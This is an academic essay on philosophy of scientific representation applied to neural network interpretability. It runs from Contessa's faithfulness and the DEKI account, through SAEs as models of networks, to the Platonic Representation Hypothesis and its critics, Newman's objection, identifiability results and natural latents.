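Scientists rarely have axioms for what they want to represent. A biologist who writes equations for a population of foxes and rabbits has to choose what to leave out, and may still be wrong about the rest. In philosophy of science, a model's target system is the part of the world the model is about. In 1991 Chris Swoyer introduced the term "surrogative reasoning" for studying one thing to learn about another, as when a traveller reads a map to find out which train to take. A single step of such reasoning is a surrogative inference.

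People make surrogative inferences with neural networks in two ways. An engineer who uses a network to predict a protein's shape treats the network as a model and the protein as its target. A researcher who trains an SAE on that network's activations treats the SAE as a model and the network as its target.

### Similarity and isomorphism

The simplest account is that a model represents its target by being similar to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) sets out the standard objections. Similarity is symmetric, so an aeroplane wing is similar to its photograph, but the wing doesn't represent the photograph. Any two things are also similar in some respect. Even a striking likeness may not be enough. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't intend to draw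 anything, so it hasn't made a picture of him.

Similarity also doesn't explain how a model can represent something incorrectly. Contessa (2007), in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, discusses the Thomson model of the atom, in which electrons sit in a ball of positive charge. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at gold foil and found that about one in 20,000 were deflected by an average of 90 degrees, which could never happen if the model were right. The Thomson model was wrong, but it was plainly still a model of the atom. If a model represents only what it resembles in the relevant respects, then it wasn't one.

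Some philosophers replace similarity with isomorphism, a one-to-one match between the objects in two structures that preserves the relations among them. Isomorphism is symmetric too, and it makes error even harder to explain, because a model with any mistake in its structure no longer matches. It also doesn't determine which system a model is about, because different systems can share a structure. A pendulum, for example, has the same mathematical structure as a certain kind of electric circuit. Similarly, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which matches the seven notes of a musical scale as well as it matches the days.

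An isomorphism holds only between structures, so before a model can be isomorphic to foxes and rabbits, somebody has to describe the animals as a set of objects with relations. Different descriptions give different structures. Some philosophers reply that models match structured data about the target, but then it is unclear whether the model represents the animals or only the data.

Ronald Giere's solution was to include the scientist, who proposes that the model is similar to the target in certain respects, to a certain degree and for a certain purpose. This explains how a model can misrepresent its target, because the proposal can be false. It also gives representation a direction, since nobody proposes to use the wing to learn about the photograph. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the scientist's proposal then makes the model a representation, and similarity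 only determines whether that representation is accurate.

### Valid and sound inferences

Contessa builds an account of faithfulness on this distinction. Both the logo and the map of the London Underground stand for the rail network, but only the map lets us work out how to get from one station to another. We can do this because we have an interpretation of the map, in which each labelled circle or tab stands for one station and a coloured line between two of them stands for a direct train.

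The interpretation gives us rules of inference. A coloured line connects Holborn to Bethnal Green on the map, so we may infer that direct trains run between them, and that none run between Holborn and Highbury & Islington, which no single line connects. Contessa calls an inference valid if it follows these rules, and sound if it is valid and its conclusion is true of the target. A representation is completely faithful if all valid inferences are sound, partially faithful if some are, and completely unfaithful if none are.

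A 1930s map of the London Underground shows no direct line between Euston and Oxford Circus. Inferring from the map that no direct train connects them is still valid, but it is no longer sound, because the Victoria line now connects them. The old map is therefore only partially faithful to today's network, although it was faithful to the network of its time. Someone who knows that London has added lines since then can still use the map by trusting the connections it shows and concluding nothing from the ones it lacks.

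A completely faithful map doesn't have to include everything. The current map leaves out the layout of each station, but its interpretation doesn't allow any inferences about layout. Complete faithfulness is therefore easy to achieve if the interpretation allows very few inferences. For example, a map from which we can infer only that there is a station called Holborn is completely faithful but almost useless.

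To apply the definition to Othello-GPT, suppose a researcher takes each square's "mine or yours" direction to stand for who holds that square. The researcher can then validly infer who holds a square from the network's activation. With the best linear probe, 99.6% of these inferences are sound, so under this interpretation the network is a very faithful representation of the board, but not a completely faithful one. It represents the board for the researcher, who adopts the interpretation. We would need a theory of content to say whether the direction also represents the board for the network.

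Contessa admits that interpretations are easy to make up. We could take the electron in Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom to stand for a hockey puck, and the nucleus to stand for the frozen pond it slides on. It would then be valid to infer that the puck has a negative charge. Contessa accepts that the model would represent the puck, but completely unfaithfully. *Epistemic representation, informativeness and the aim of faithful representation* (Bolinska, 2013) gives more weight to the user's aim of representing the target faithfully. Someone playing with the Rutherford model in this way would not have that aim.

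Mauricio Suárez, whose work Contessa builds on, holds an inferential view, on which a model represents a target only if its users direct it at that target and it allows competent people to draw inferences about the target. Suárez doesn't look for a deeper relation that explains these inferences, and compares this restraint to theories on which there is nothing deep to say about truth. Contessa objects that this makes our ability to learn from models mysterious, and argues that inference is a sign of representation rather than what it consists in, just as spots are a sign of measles. Contessa's own account explains where the rules of inference come from, but Contessa leaves it to a further theory to explain why following them should lead to true conclusions.

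### Models of things that don't exist

Physicists once made detailed models of the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Biologists have modelled populations with four sexes. Neither target exists, so the models have nothing to resemble, and no inference from them can be true of their target.

Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin developed a distinction between what a picture represents and what kind of picture it is. A painting of a unicorn isn't a representation *of* anything, because there are no unicorns. But it is a unicorn-representation, which is a kind of picture, as a landscape is. A picture's kind can also differ from its subject. A caricature of Churchill as a bulldog is a dog-representation, but it is a representation of Churchill.

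Roman Frigg and James Nguyen extended this idea to science. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific representation*, call their account DEKI, after its four conditions: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. One of their examples is the Phillips–Newlyn machine, a system of pipes and tanks that economists used as a model of a national economy. An interpretation turns the plumbing into an economy-representation by matching a litre of water to a sum of money. The machine then represents a real economy if it meets the four conditions:

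- It denotes that economy, as a name denotes a person.
- It exemplifies certain properties, which means that it has them under the interpretation and draws attention to them. A curtain sample exemplifies its colour but not the country it came from.
- A key translates these properties into the ones that the economy is supposed to have. For example, a few minutes in the machine may stand for a much longer period in the economy.
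- Its users impute the translated properties to the economy.

The key allows a model to be accurate without being similar to its target. If a model bridge has a scale of 1 to 50, the key converts its span of 2 metres into a span of 100 metres for the real bridge. *Representation and Artefactualism* (Sartori 2026) defines a model as accurate about certain properties if the key converts properties the model exemplifies into them, users impute them to the target, and the target has them.

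On this definition, a model without a target can't be accurate, but its users can still reason about it correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a model population has four equally common sexes, and any two individuals of different sexes can mate. If the population is large, the chance that two randomly chosen individuals can mate is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, compared with 1/2 for two sexes. Anyone who says 2/3 is wrong, even though no such population exists. Sartori calls this kind of correctness internal, and distinguishes it from external correctness, which depends on the state of the world. So a model without a target can be internally correct but not faithful.

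Philosophers known as artefactualists, including Tarja Knuuttila, Adrian Currie and Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira, think of models as tools that people build and use, and deny that a model needs to represent anything to succeed. Knuuttila's example is an economic model that James Tobin published in 1970. Milton Friedman had argued from the timing of changes in money and inflation that monetary policy caused the changes in inflation. Tobin's model produced the same cycles from very different assumptions. It succeeded as an argument against Friedman without describing any real economy.

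Sartori accepts that some models represent nothing, but argues that Tobin's model can represent something. The key only has to translate "money and inflation move in this way" into "a real economy could behave like this for these reasons". This is convincing because Tobin's model would be no threat to Friedman's explanation if it had no bearing on real economies. Toy networks work in much the same way. Olah's toy layer and transcoder didn't represent any particular language model, but they supported a claim about what could happen in one.

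### Do deep networks represent the world?

Scientists now use deep networks to predict the weather, the properties of materials and the shapes of proteins. Philosophers disagree about whether these networks represent what they predict the way Rutherford's model represents the atom.

In the standard equation for a pendulum, one symbol stands for the length of the string and another for the strength of gravity. Florian Boge doubted that deep networks have enough of this kind of content. Training sets their weights automatically, and nobody assigns a meaning to each one. Only the inputs and outputs have a clear interpretation, so scientists can't reason from a part of the network to a part of the world as they can with the pendulum equation.

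Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that a network's inputs and outputs are enough to give it a target. If the inputs are people's heights and weights, the network is about those people. But Duede finds no good reason to think that the units and weights in between stand for particular aspects of the target. He therefore compares networks to highly idealised models such as lattice gas automata, which represent a fluid as points moving in discrete steps on a grid. These models reproduce the large-scale flow of real fluids, but anyone who treated the grid as a description of what fluids are made of would draw false conclusions.

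Duede criticises a study of a network that predicts the energy released or absorbed when a material forms. The researchers observed that early layers grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential chemistry. Duede replies that this assumes the layers have chemical content. He also argues that individual units are unlikely to have stable meanings, because retraining a network changes what all of them contribute.

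This is a good reason not to read meanings into single units, but it doesn't rule out features that are directions, which can persist even when every unit changes. Duede's conclusion is also about what we may assume of networks in general, so it allows for exceptions such as Othello-GPT.

Emily Sullivan defends networks as a source of understanding. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Sullivan argues that the main limit on our understanding is a lack of evidence linking the model to the phenomenon, not the model's complexity. *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2023) compares networks to toy models, which are so simple that they bear little resemblance to their targets. Scientists still learn from toy models, and Sullivan argues that the strategies that explain how they do so can also explain how they learn from networks. In a conference abstract for the same argument,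 *Do Machine Learning Models Represent their Targets?*, Sullivan writes that if highly idealised models can represent phenomena, so can machine-learning models.

The comparison works against anyone who thinks representation requires similarity, but less well against Boge, because toy models usually have parts that we know how to interpret. Kieval (2026) develops this point in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*. On what he calls substantive views, a relation such as similarity or denotation explains why we can learn from a model, and scientists establish this relation by matching parts of the model to parts of the target. People who use a generic network, a standard design with little knowledge of the subject built in, normally skip this step. They feed in data and read off a prediction. Kieval concludes that on these views a generic network doesn't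 represent its target.

Deflationary views, such as Suárez's, require only a practice of drawing justified inferences. Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord list five things that scientists need for this. For a weather model, they would be:

| Requirement | What it means for a weather model |
|---|---|
| Derivation | The forecast follows from the model |
| Characterisation | Scientists have interpreted the model's parts in terms of the weather |
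| Relevance | The interpreted model can answer the question asked |
| Measurement | Justified measurements supply the model's values |
| No defeaters | No known fact undermines the conclusion |

According to Kieval, a generic network can meet the other requirements but lacks characterisation. Its users make only the simplest kind of surrogative inference, from the network's output to a claim about the world. Suárez could count this as representation, but Kieval worries that the term would then mean very little, because any device with useful outputs would qualify.

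Kieval's solution is to build knowledge of the target into the network's design. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has components that push its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality. For example, if A is 4 units from B and B is 3 units from C, A can't be more than 7 units from C. A design that fits what scientists already know about proteins gives them some reason to expect the network has learned real structure, even if they can't read its internal states. Kieval calls this indirect characterisation.

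Such constraints make a network more trustworthy, but a set of distances can satisfy the triangle inequality and still be wrong for every protein. Kieval also accepts that indirect characterisation does not meet Khalifa, Millson and Risjord's requirements, so the repair works only on a less strict deflationary view. A network with a generic design can also learn real structure, as probes and interventions showed in Othello-GPT.

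Kieval doubts that such methods can teach us about the world. He argues that probes are "directed at the wrong target" because they explain what a network does, not the phenomenon it predicts. Duede similarly distinguishes model-directed from world-directed interpretation. Suppose a network predicts from medical scans which tumours will spread, and a probe and an intervention establish that it relies on the tumour's width. We then know how the network makes its predictions, but not whether width makes tumours spread, since wide tumours may simply be older.

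Kieval is right that we need separate evidence to draw conclusions about the world from the network. But probes can help by supplying the characterisation that he finds missing. Once doctors know that a direction stands for width, they can compare the network's reasoning with what they know about tumours and test the connection in new patients. His objection also applies only to people who want to learn about tumours. The network itself is the right target for someone who wants to know whether it is safe to use.

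### SAEs and probes as models of a network

If the network is the target, an SAE or a probe is a scientific model like any other. Simpler methods set a precedent by approximating an opaque network with a small model that a person can follow. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez treats these as toy models and asks what kind of understanding they provide.

On DEKI, an SAE denotes a particular layer of a particular network. The researcher's interpretation makes each latent stand for a feature and its activity level stand for the feature's strength. There may also be a need for a key. Suppose a feature has strength 3 along a direction of length one, only one latent is active, and the penalty λ is 0.4. Training then chooses the activity level z that minimises

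(3 − z)² + 0.4z

The minimum is at z = 2.8 because lowering z from 3 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Reading the level directly therefore underestimates the feature. A key that adds 0.2 to every active latent corrects this, just as a scale factor corrects for the size of a model bridge. Real SAEs have many overlapping latents, so their distortions are harder to correct, but distortion alone doesn't make an SAE unfaithful.

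Contessa's definition explains why two researchers can disagree about the same SAE. Because of absorption, a researcher can't soundly infer from an inactive "starts with L" latent that the network isn't representing the letter. A researcher who infers only that *some* active latents together approximate the activation can avoid this mistake. The second interpretation is weaker but more faithful.

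The same is true of Olah's transcoder. If we use it only to predict the layer's output on the repeated list, and don't take its latents to stand for anything, every inference is sound. But if we take the latents to stand for steps in the layer's computation, some inferences are unsound, which we can show by changing one number in the list. Whether an explanation is faithful to the model therefore depends partly on which parts of the explanation are supposed to stand for something.

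Many researchers have taken an SAE's list to represent the network's own features. If the network has no canonical decomposition, the SAE has no target under this interpretation, just as a model of the ether has none. The SAE would still have a target as a model of the layer's activations, which do exist. Similarly, when scientists gave up the ether, they could keep some of the equations they had derived for it, because those equations also described light.

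### Does purpose make faithfulness arbitrary?

Most of these accounts leave something to the user.

| Account | When a model is faithful | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Simple similarity or isomorphism | Whenever it represents at all | Nothing |
| Giere's similarity | When it is similar to the target in the stated respects | Which respects matter |
| Contessa's interpretation | When every valid inference is sound | What each part stands for |
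| Suárez's inferential view | When the inferences lead to truths | What the model is about |
| DEKI | When the target has the imputed properties | The interpretation and the key |

Artefactualists give purpose the largest role, judging a model mainly by how well it serves its users. A tool can serve its purpose without being faithful to anything, so on their view faithfulness may be the wrong thing to ask about.

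Chakravartty (2009), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, describes the conflict between accounts based on objective relations and those based on what users do as only apparent. That seems right for faithfulness, because most of these accounts need both objective relations and users. Users decide that a coloured line stands for a direct train, but whether a train runs from Euston to Oxford Circus isn't up to them. Sartori similarly accepts that interpretations and keys depend on people and contexts, but argues that they aren't ad hoc, because scientists develop them from background knowledge to get the target right.

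Scientists don't always do so, however, and the definitions don't require it. Someone with the 1930s map could look up today's trains and write a new key, on which a missing line between Euston and Oxford Circus means that direct trains do run between them. Enough such rules would make every inference from the old map sound, but the rules would contain all the information. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, which fitted an algorithm to a network with random weights, have the same fault.

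Researchers can guard against this by fixing the interpretation and the key before looking at the test cases. If a key written for some of a map's stations also works for stations its author never checked, the map must be supplying some of the information. In the same way, a researcher who has labelled an SAE latent "French" can commit to the inferences the label allows and then test them on new texts.

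Different purposes can still lead to different verdicts. Suppose the latent is active on every French text and no others, but setting it to zero doesn't stop the network from writing in French, because other latents carry the same information. Someone sorting texts by language uses the latent only to infer that a text is French, and is always right. If someone else wants to stop the network from writing in French and infers that switching off the latent will work, that inference is wrong. The two can agree on all the facts about the latent and still reach different verdicts, because they used it to draw different conclusions.

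## Does the world supply one target that all networks approach?

People who draw different inferences from the same latent can judge it differently, so the standard depends partly on the user's purpose. The world might set the standard instead. The strongest case for such a canonical target is that networks built for different purposes, from different kinds of data, might all come to represent things in the same way, which nobody's purpose would explain.

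### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that large networks recover the reality that produces them.

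Two networks can have different numbers of units, so their activations can't be compared number by number. Huh and colleagues instead run the same items through both networks, calculate how similar each network's activations are for every pair of items, and check whether the two networks give the same pattern of similarities. Their main measure is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model. If a lighthouse photograph and its caption have two of their ten neighbours in common, the score for that item is 0.2.

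Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models better, even if they had learned only from text. They suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are better at finding the simplest of them. But even the best-matched vision and language models shared only about 16% of their nearest neighbours. Random lists would share about 1%, so the match is not just chance, but they leave open whether it is a strong match with some noise or a poor one.

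### Correcting for chance

Two networks can also look similar by chance, and this is more likely when the networks are larger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wider networks have more numbers in each activation, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data, much as extra dimensions help a linear probe fit random labels. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so having more pairs raises the best score by chance.

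To measure these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold that unrelated pairs rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17.

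They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | All the similarities together | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Positions, after rotating one network to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
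| Mutual nearest neighbours | The ten nearest items | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but they find little evidence that the networks' overall geometry is converging. Even the distances between near neighbours didn't match. They call their conclusion the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. It is a weaker claim, since networks with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

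One reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), points out that the local measure depends only on which items are close, while the global ones also depend on distances. To compare global structure without comparing distances, the paper uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. More capable vision and language models shared more of these links, even after calibration. The trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths.

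Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that this tree is less global than it seems. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the models shared. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but the rate of matching showed no clear trend as models grew.

Shi and colleagues also question Gröger and colleagues' negative result. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the layers that match best on the real pairs. If the threshold grows faster than the real score, calibration can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that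 global convergence is still an open question. The answer also depends on how researchers prepare the activations. In one family, normalising them differently reversed the trends for CKA and for nearest neighbours.

### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

With only 1,024 images, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, the nearest images to a photograph of a car might show cars in the same pose, while the nearest captions name the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62.

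The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that remained after calibration was agreement about broad categories. Shi and colleagues likewise attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the change of scale. Both results are consistent with vision and language models grouping the world into similar categories but arranging the members of each category differently.

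Short captions leave out much of what an image shows, which could explain the difference. Koepke and colleagues therefore tried captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved, but it stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words, still well below the agreement between two vision models. Among recent language models, agreement also levelled off as performance on reasoning benchmarks improved, although the upward trend partly continued for benchmarks closer to text prediction.

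Networks' agreement on broad categories is some evidence that the world constrains what they learn. But people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so the categories could come from human habits as well as from the world. Networks trained on the same kind of data match more closely than those trained on different kinds, which suggests that shared inputs matter a lot.

### A proof for an idealised world

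Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for convergence. They imagine a world made of separate events and a network that learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. The best representation for this task makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose dogs occur with probability 0.1, leads with probability 0.05, and the two as a nearby pair with probability 0.04. If they were independent, they would occur as a pair with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so their pointwise mutual information is log₂(0.04 ÷ 0.005) = 3. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and words, so a vision model and a language model will learn the same similarities.

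*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a critical discussion, traces the shared structure to this one-to-one assumption and calls the Platonic reading "unmotivated". If captions violated this assumption by using one word for both dogs and equally common wolves that are never near leads, the word would have a probability of 0.2, and its value with "lead" would be log₂(0.04 ÷ 0.01) = 2. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations lose information, and that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

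Even in the idealised world, someone has to decide what counts as close together in time. Dogs and leads occur within the same minute, but sowing and harvest are months apart, so a short window and a long one give different similarities. Shi and colleagues also proved that, in a version of this world, two standard training objectives lead to representations whose distances are in the same order but have different sizes. In one case, squared distances of 1 and 2 under the first objective become about 0.79 and 1.26 under the second. The world can therefore determine which things are more alike without determining the exact distances between their representations.

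### What shared structure leaves open

Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that convergence doesn't show what networks represent. If two image classifiers both place badly lit horses among the dogs, the similarities among their internal states can match perfectly, but this doesn't settle whether placing the horses there is a mistake. Landau and Keren think that question requires an account of what the states do for the rest of the network, and therefore an account of the task.

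They accept a weaker reading of the hypothesis, that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their observations. The stronger reading, that networks are recovering the structure of reality itself, needs a theory of content. Huh and colleagues allow the weaker reading, since an "event" in their proof can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning.

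Landau and Keren also cite the calibration results as a sign that the problem matters in practice. But chance similarity is a separate problem. The neighbourhoods that two networks share after calibration aren't due to chance, but it is still unclear whether they concern dogs, photographs of dogs or the way people talk about dogs.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell faced a more general version of this difficulty. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he held that we know the structure of the physical world but not the nature of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that we would then know almost nothing about that world, because any collection of the right size can be given any structure.

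The days of the week form a cycle of seven. We can give any seven coins the same structure by writing a different day on each and saying that one coin "follows" another if its day does. Any coins will do because we chose the relation to fit. So if all we know about some unseen things is that *some* relation arranges them in a cycle of seven, we know only that there are seven of them.

We could use the same trick to make a set of pebbles match a language model perfectly, by assigning one pebble to each of 1,024 captions and defining the similarity of two pebbles as the similarity of the model's activations for their captions. So a match with "the structure of reality" means little until someone specifies which things and which relations are being matched.

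Newman's objection doesn't apply to the experiments, because researchers fix the pairs of images and captions, and the way of calculating similarity, before they see the result. Shuffling the captions removes most of the match between neighbours, which couldn't happen if every pairing matched equally well. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares language models with brain scans, also replies that the objection applies only if we claim merely that some relation exists.

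This reply defends the comparison between two networks, but not the further step from the networks to the world. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes two readings of Russell. On one, we know only how many things there are, while on the other, we know the structure of the relations among things but not which things they are. The second kind of knowledge is far from trivial, but it doesn't supply a target, because a network that captured the cycle perfectly could still be about days, coins or musical notes.

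### Contact with the world

Causes can help decide between them. If Mondays affect a network's activations and coins don't, the network isn't about coins. Russell gave a similar answer in a letter to Newman. He conceded the objection and said he had always assumed that our perceptions were continuous in space and time with the rest of the physical world. The relations between perceptions and their causes would then be real, and nobody could define them at will.

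Causal contact rules out the pebbles, but it doesn't determine which link in a causal chain is represented, as Fodor pointed out. The difficulty is greater for a language model that receives only text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and begins to answer them. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the word with the thing.

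One answer is that text gives a language model indirect contact with the world, because people often write "coconut" when there are coconuts around. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) doubts that this is enough, since people also write about absent, imaginary and future coconuts. He looks instead to a match between the structure of a system's internal states and the structure of what they represent, but accepts that such matches are too easy to find. A match contributes to content only if the system uses it and this use explains why the system succeeds at a task. For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus that stand for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of navigation, the rat uses this pattern to work out the shortest route, so a closer match between the pattern and the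 layout of the places would make the rat more successful.

Language models arrange colour words in roughly the way people perceive colours. This arrangement could represent colour, but colour words form much the same pattern in text, and a model might use only that pattern. Williams takes seriously the possibility that language models represent the world beyond text, provided that they can perform tasks in which success depends on that world. A match with a vision model isn't enough to show that they do, because it doesn't show that either model uses the structure they share.

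### Recovering hidden factors

The process that generates the data might supply a target more directly. A photograph depends on the position, colour and lighting of the objects in it. If training could recover such hidden factors from photographs alone, what those factors are wouldn't depend on the network or on anyone's purpose.

The data don't always contain enough information for this. Suppose the hidden factors z₁ and z₂ are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. We observe them after a rotation of 45 degrees:

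x₁ = (z₁ − z₂) ÷ √2
x₂ = (z₁ + z₂) ÷ √2

x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians too. A plot of the data is a round cloud with no preferred axes. A model that treated x₁ and x₂ as the original factors would fit the data perfectly, and more data wouldn't reveal the error.

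Now suppose each factor is a coin toss, with a value of 1 or −1. The four combinations form a square, and the rotation turns them into the points (0, √2), (√2, 0), (−√2, 0) and (0, −√2). If x₁ is 0, x₂ can't be 0, so the rotated variables are no longer independent. We can recover the original axes by looking for a rotation that makes the variables independent again. This is the idea behind independent component analysis. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that it works for linear mixtures of independent factors if at most one factor is Gaussian. It recovers the factors up to their order, sign and scale, since the data don't determine which factor to list first or what units to use.

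If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence alone is not enough to identify the factors. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that there are then many ways to turn the same data into independent factors. Hyvärinen, Hiroaki Sasaki and Richard Turner proved in 2019 that we can recover the factors if we also observe another variable, such as the time or place of each observation. The proof assumes that the factors are independent once we know this variable, and that their distributions change enough as it changes. Even then, the order of the factors remains unknown, and we recover each one only up to a one-to-one rescaling, which may be nonlinear.

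For next-word predictors, the known results mostly concern whether two networks match each other. As before, let λ(x) be the final activation for a context x and γ(y) the vector for a word y. Comparing any word with a fixed word y₀ gives

log [P(y | x) ÷ P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(y) − γ(y₀))

Suppose another network, with activations λ′ and word vectors γ′ of the same dimension d, gives the same probabilities in every context. Suppose also that there are d words whose vectors, minus the vector for y₀, are linearly independent in both networks, and let these differences be the columns of matrices L and L′. Then Lᵀλ(x) = L′ᵀλ′(x), so λ(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀλ′(x). The same invertible matrix therefore converts the second network's final activation into the first's in every context. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma published a general result of this kind in 2021.

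This is real convergence, but only up to an invertible linear map, which can mix the hidden factors, as a 45-degree rotation does. Two networks could therefore match without either having separated the factors. The theorem also covers only the final layer and assumes that the networks give exactly the same probabilities, which real networks never do. Finding individual factors requires a further assumption, such as that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, or that they meet the sparsity and richness conditions of the atomic features theorem.

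Training can also make networks agree where the data don't determine a single solution. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size agreed on distances, because each network kept traces of its random starting weights. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, they agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples, because the penalty selected one of many equally good solutions. Results for image networks were more mixed, but the autoencoder result shows that agreement can come from a shared training method rather than from the world.

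### Natural latents

Even if the data don't reveal a full list of hidden factors, there may be some variables that every good model has to include. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for these by imagining two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. (A "latent" here is a hidden variable in an agent's model, not an entry in an SAE's list.)

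Suppose one newspaper prints a match result and a crossword, and another prints the same result and a recipe. The crossword and the recipe have nothing to do with each other. The result meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the result, neither newspaper gives us any more information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the result from either newspaper alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. If Bob explains the newspapers with "the result and the crossword", which also satisfies mediation, we can read the result off his variable. We could do the same with any variable that explains the whole connection between the newspapers. Only natural latents are guaranteed to be recoverable in this way, because Bob could use the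 entire contents of either newspaper as his variable.

If two variables are both natural latents, each determines the other, so a natural latent is unique up to a one-to-one recoding. A temperature, for example, could be replaced by any code that gives each temperature its own symbol, even one that scrambles their order. This allows many more changes than converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which preserves order and relative spacing. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a natural latent to appear as a direction in activation space.

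There may also be no natural latent. If the newspapers agree on the result only 90% of the time, neither determines with certainty anything that would explain their agreement. The theorem allows for small errors, though its guarantee weakens as they grow. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always reveals which side was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first batch.

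Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many systems will come to use natural latents, because these contain the least information that connects the observations. They offer this as an intuition, and their paper contains no tests on trained networks. If a network compressed the first half of a document into one activation that predicted the second half as well as the full first half does, that activation would satisfy mediation and therefore determine any natural latent of the two halves. But a transformer can attend to every earlier position, so it doesn't need to compress the text into a single activation. Even if one activation did contain the information, later layers might have no simple way to read it.

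The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on what they are observing and how to divide it into parts, and this affects what the natural latent is about. If both newspapers copied the result from the same mistaken agency report, the natural latent is still the result they printed. The actual score meets neither condition, because no reader could work it out from either newspaper. For a network trained only on newspapers, the common variable under the theorem would be the printed result, whether or not it was correct.
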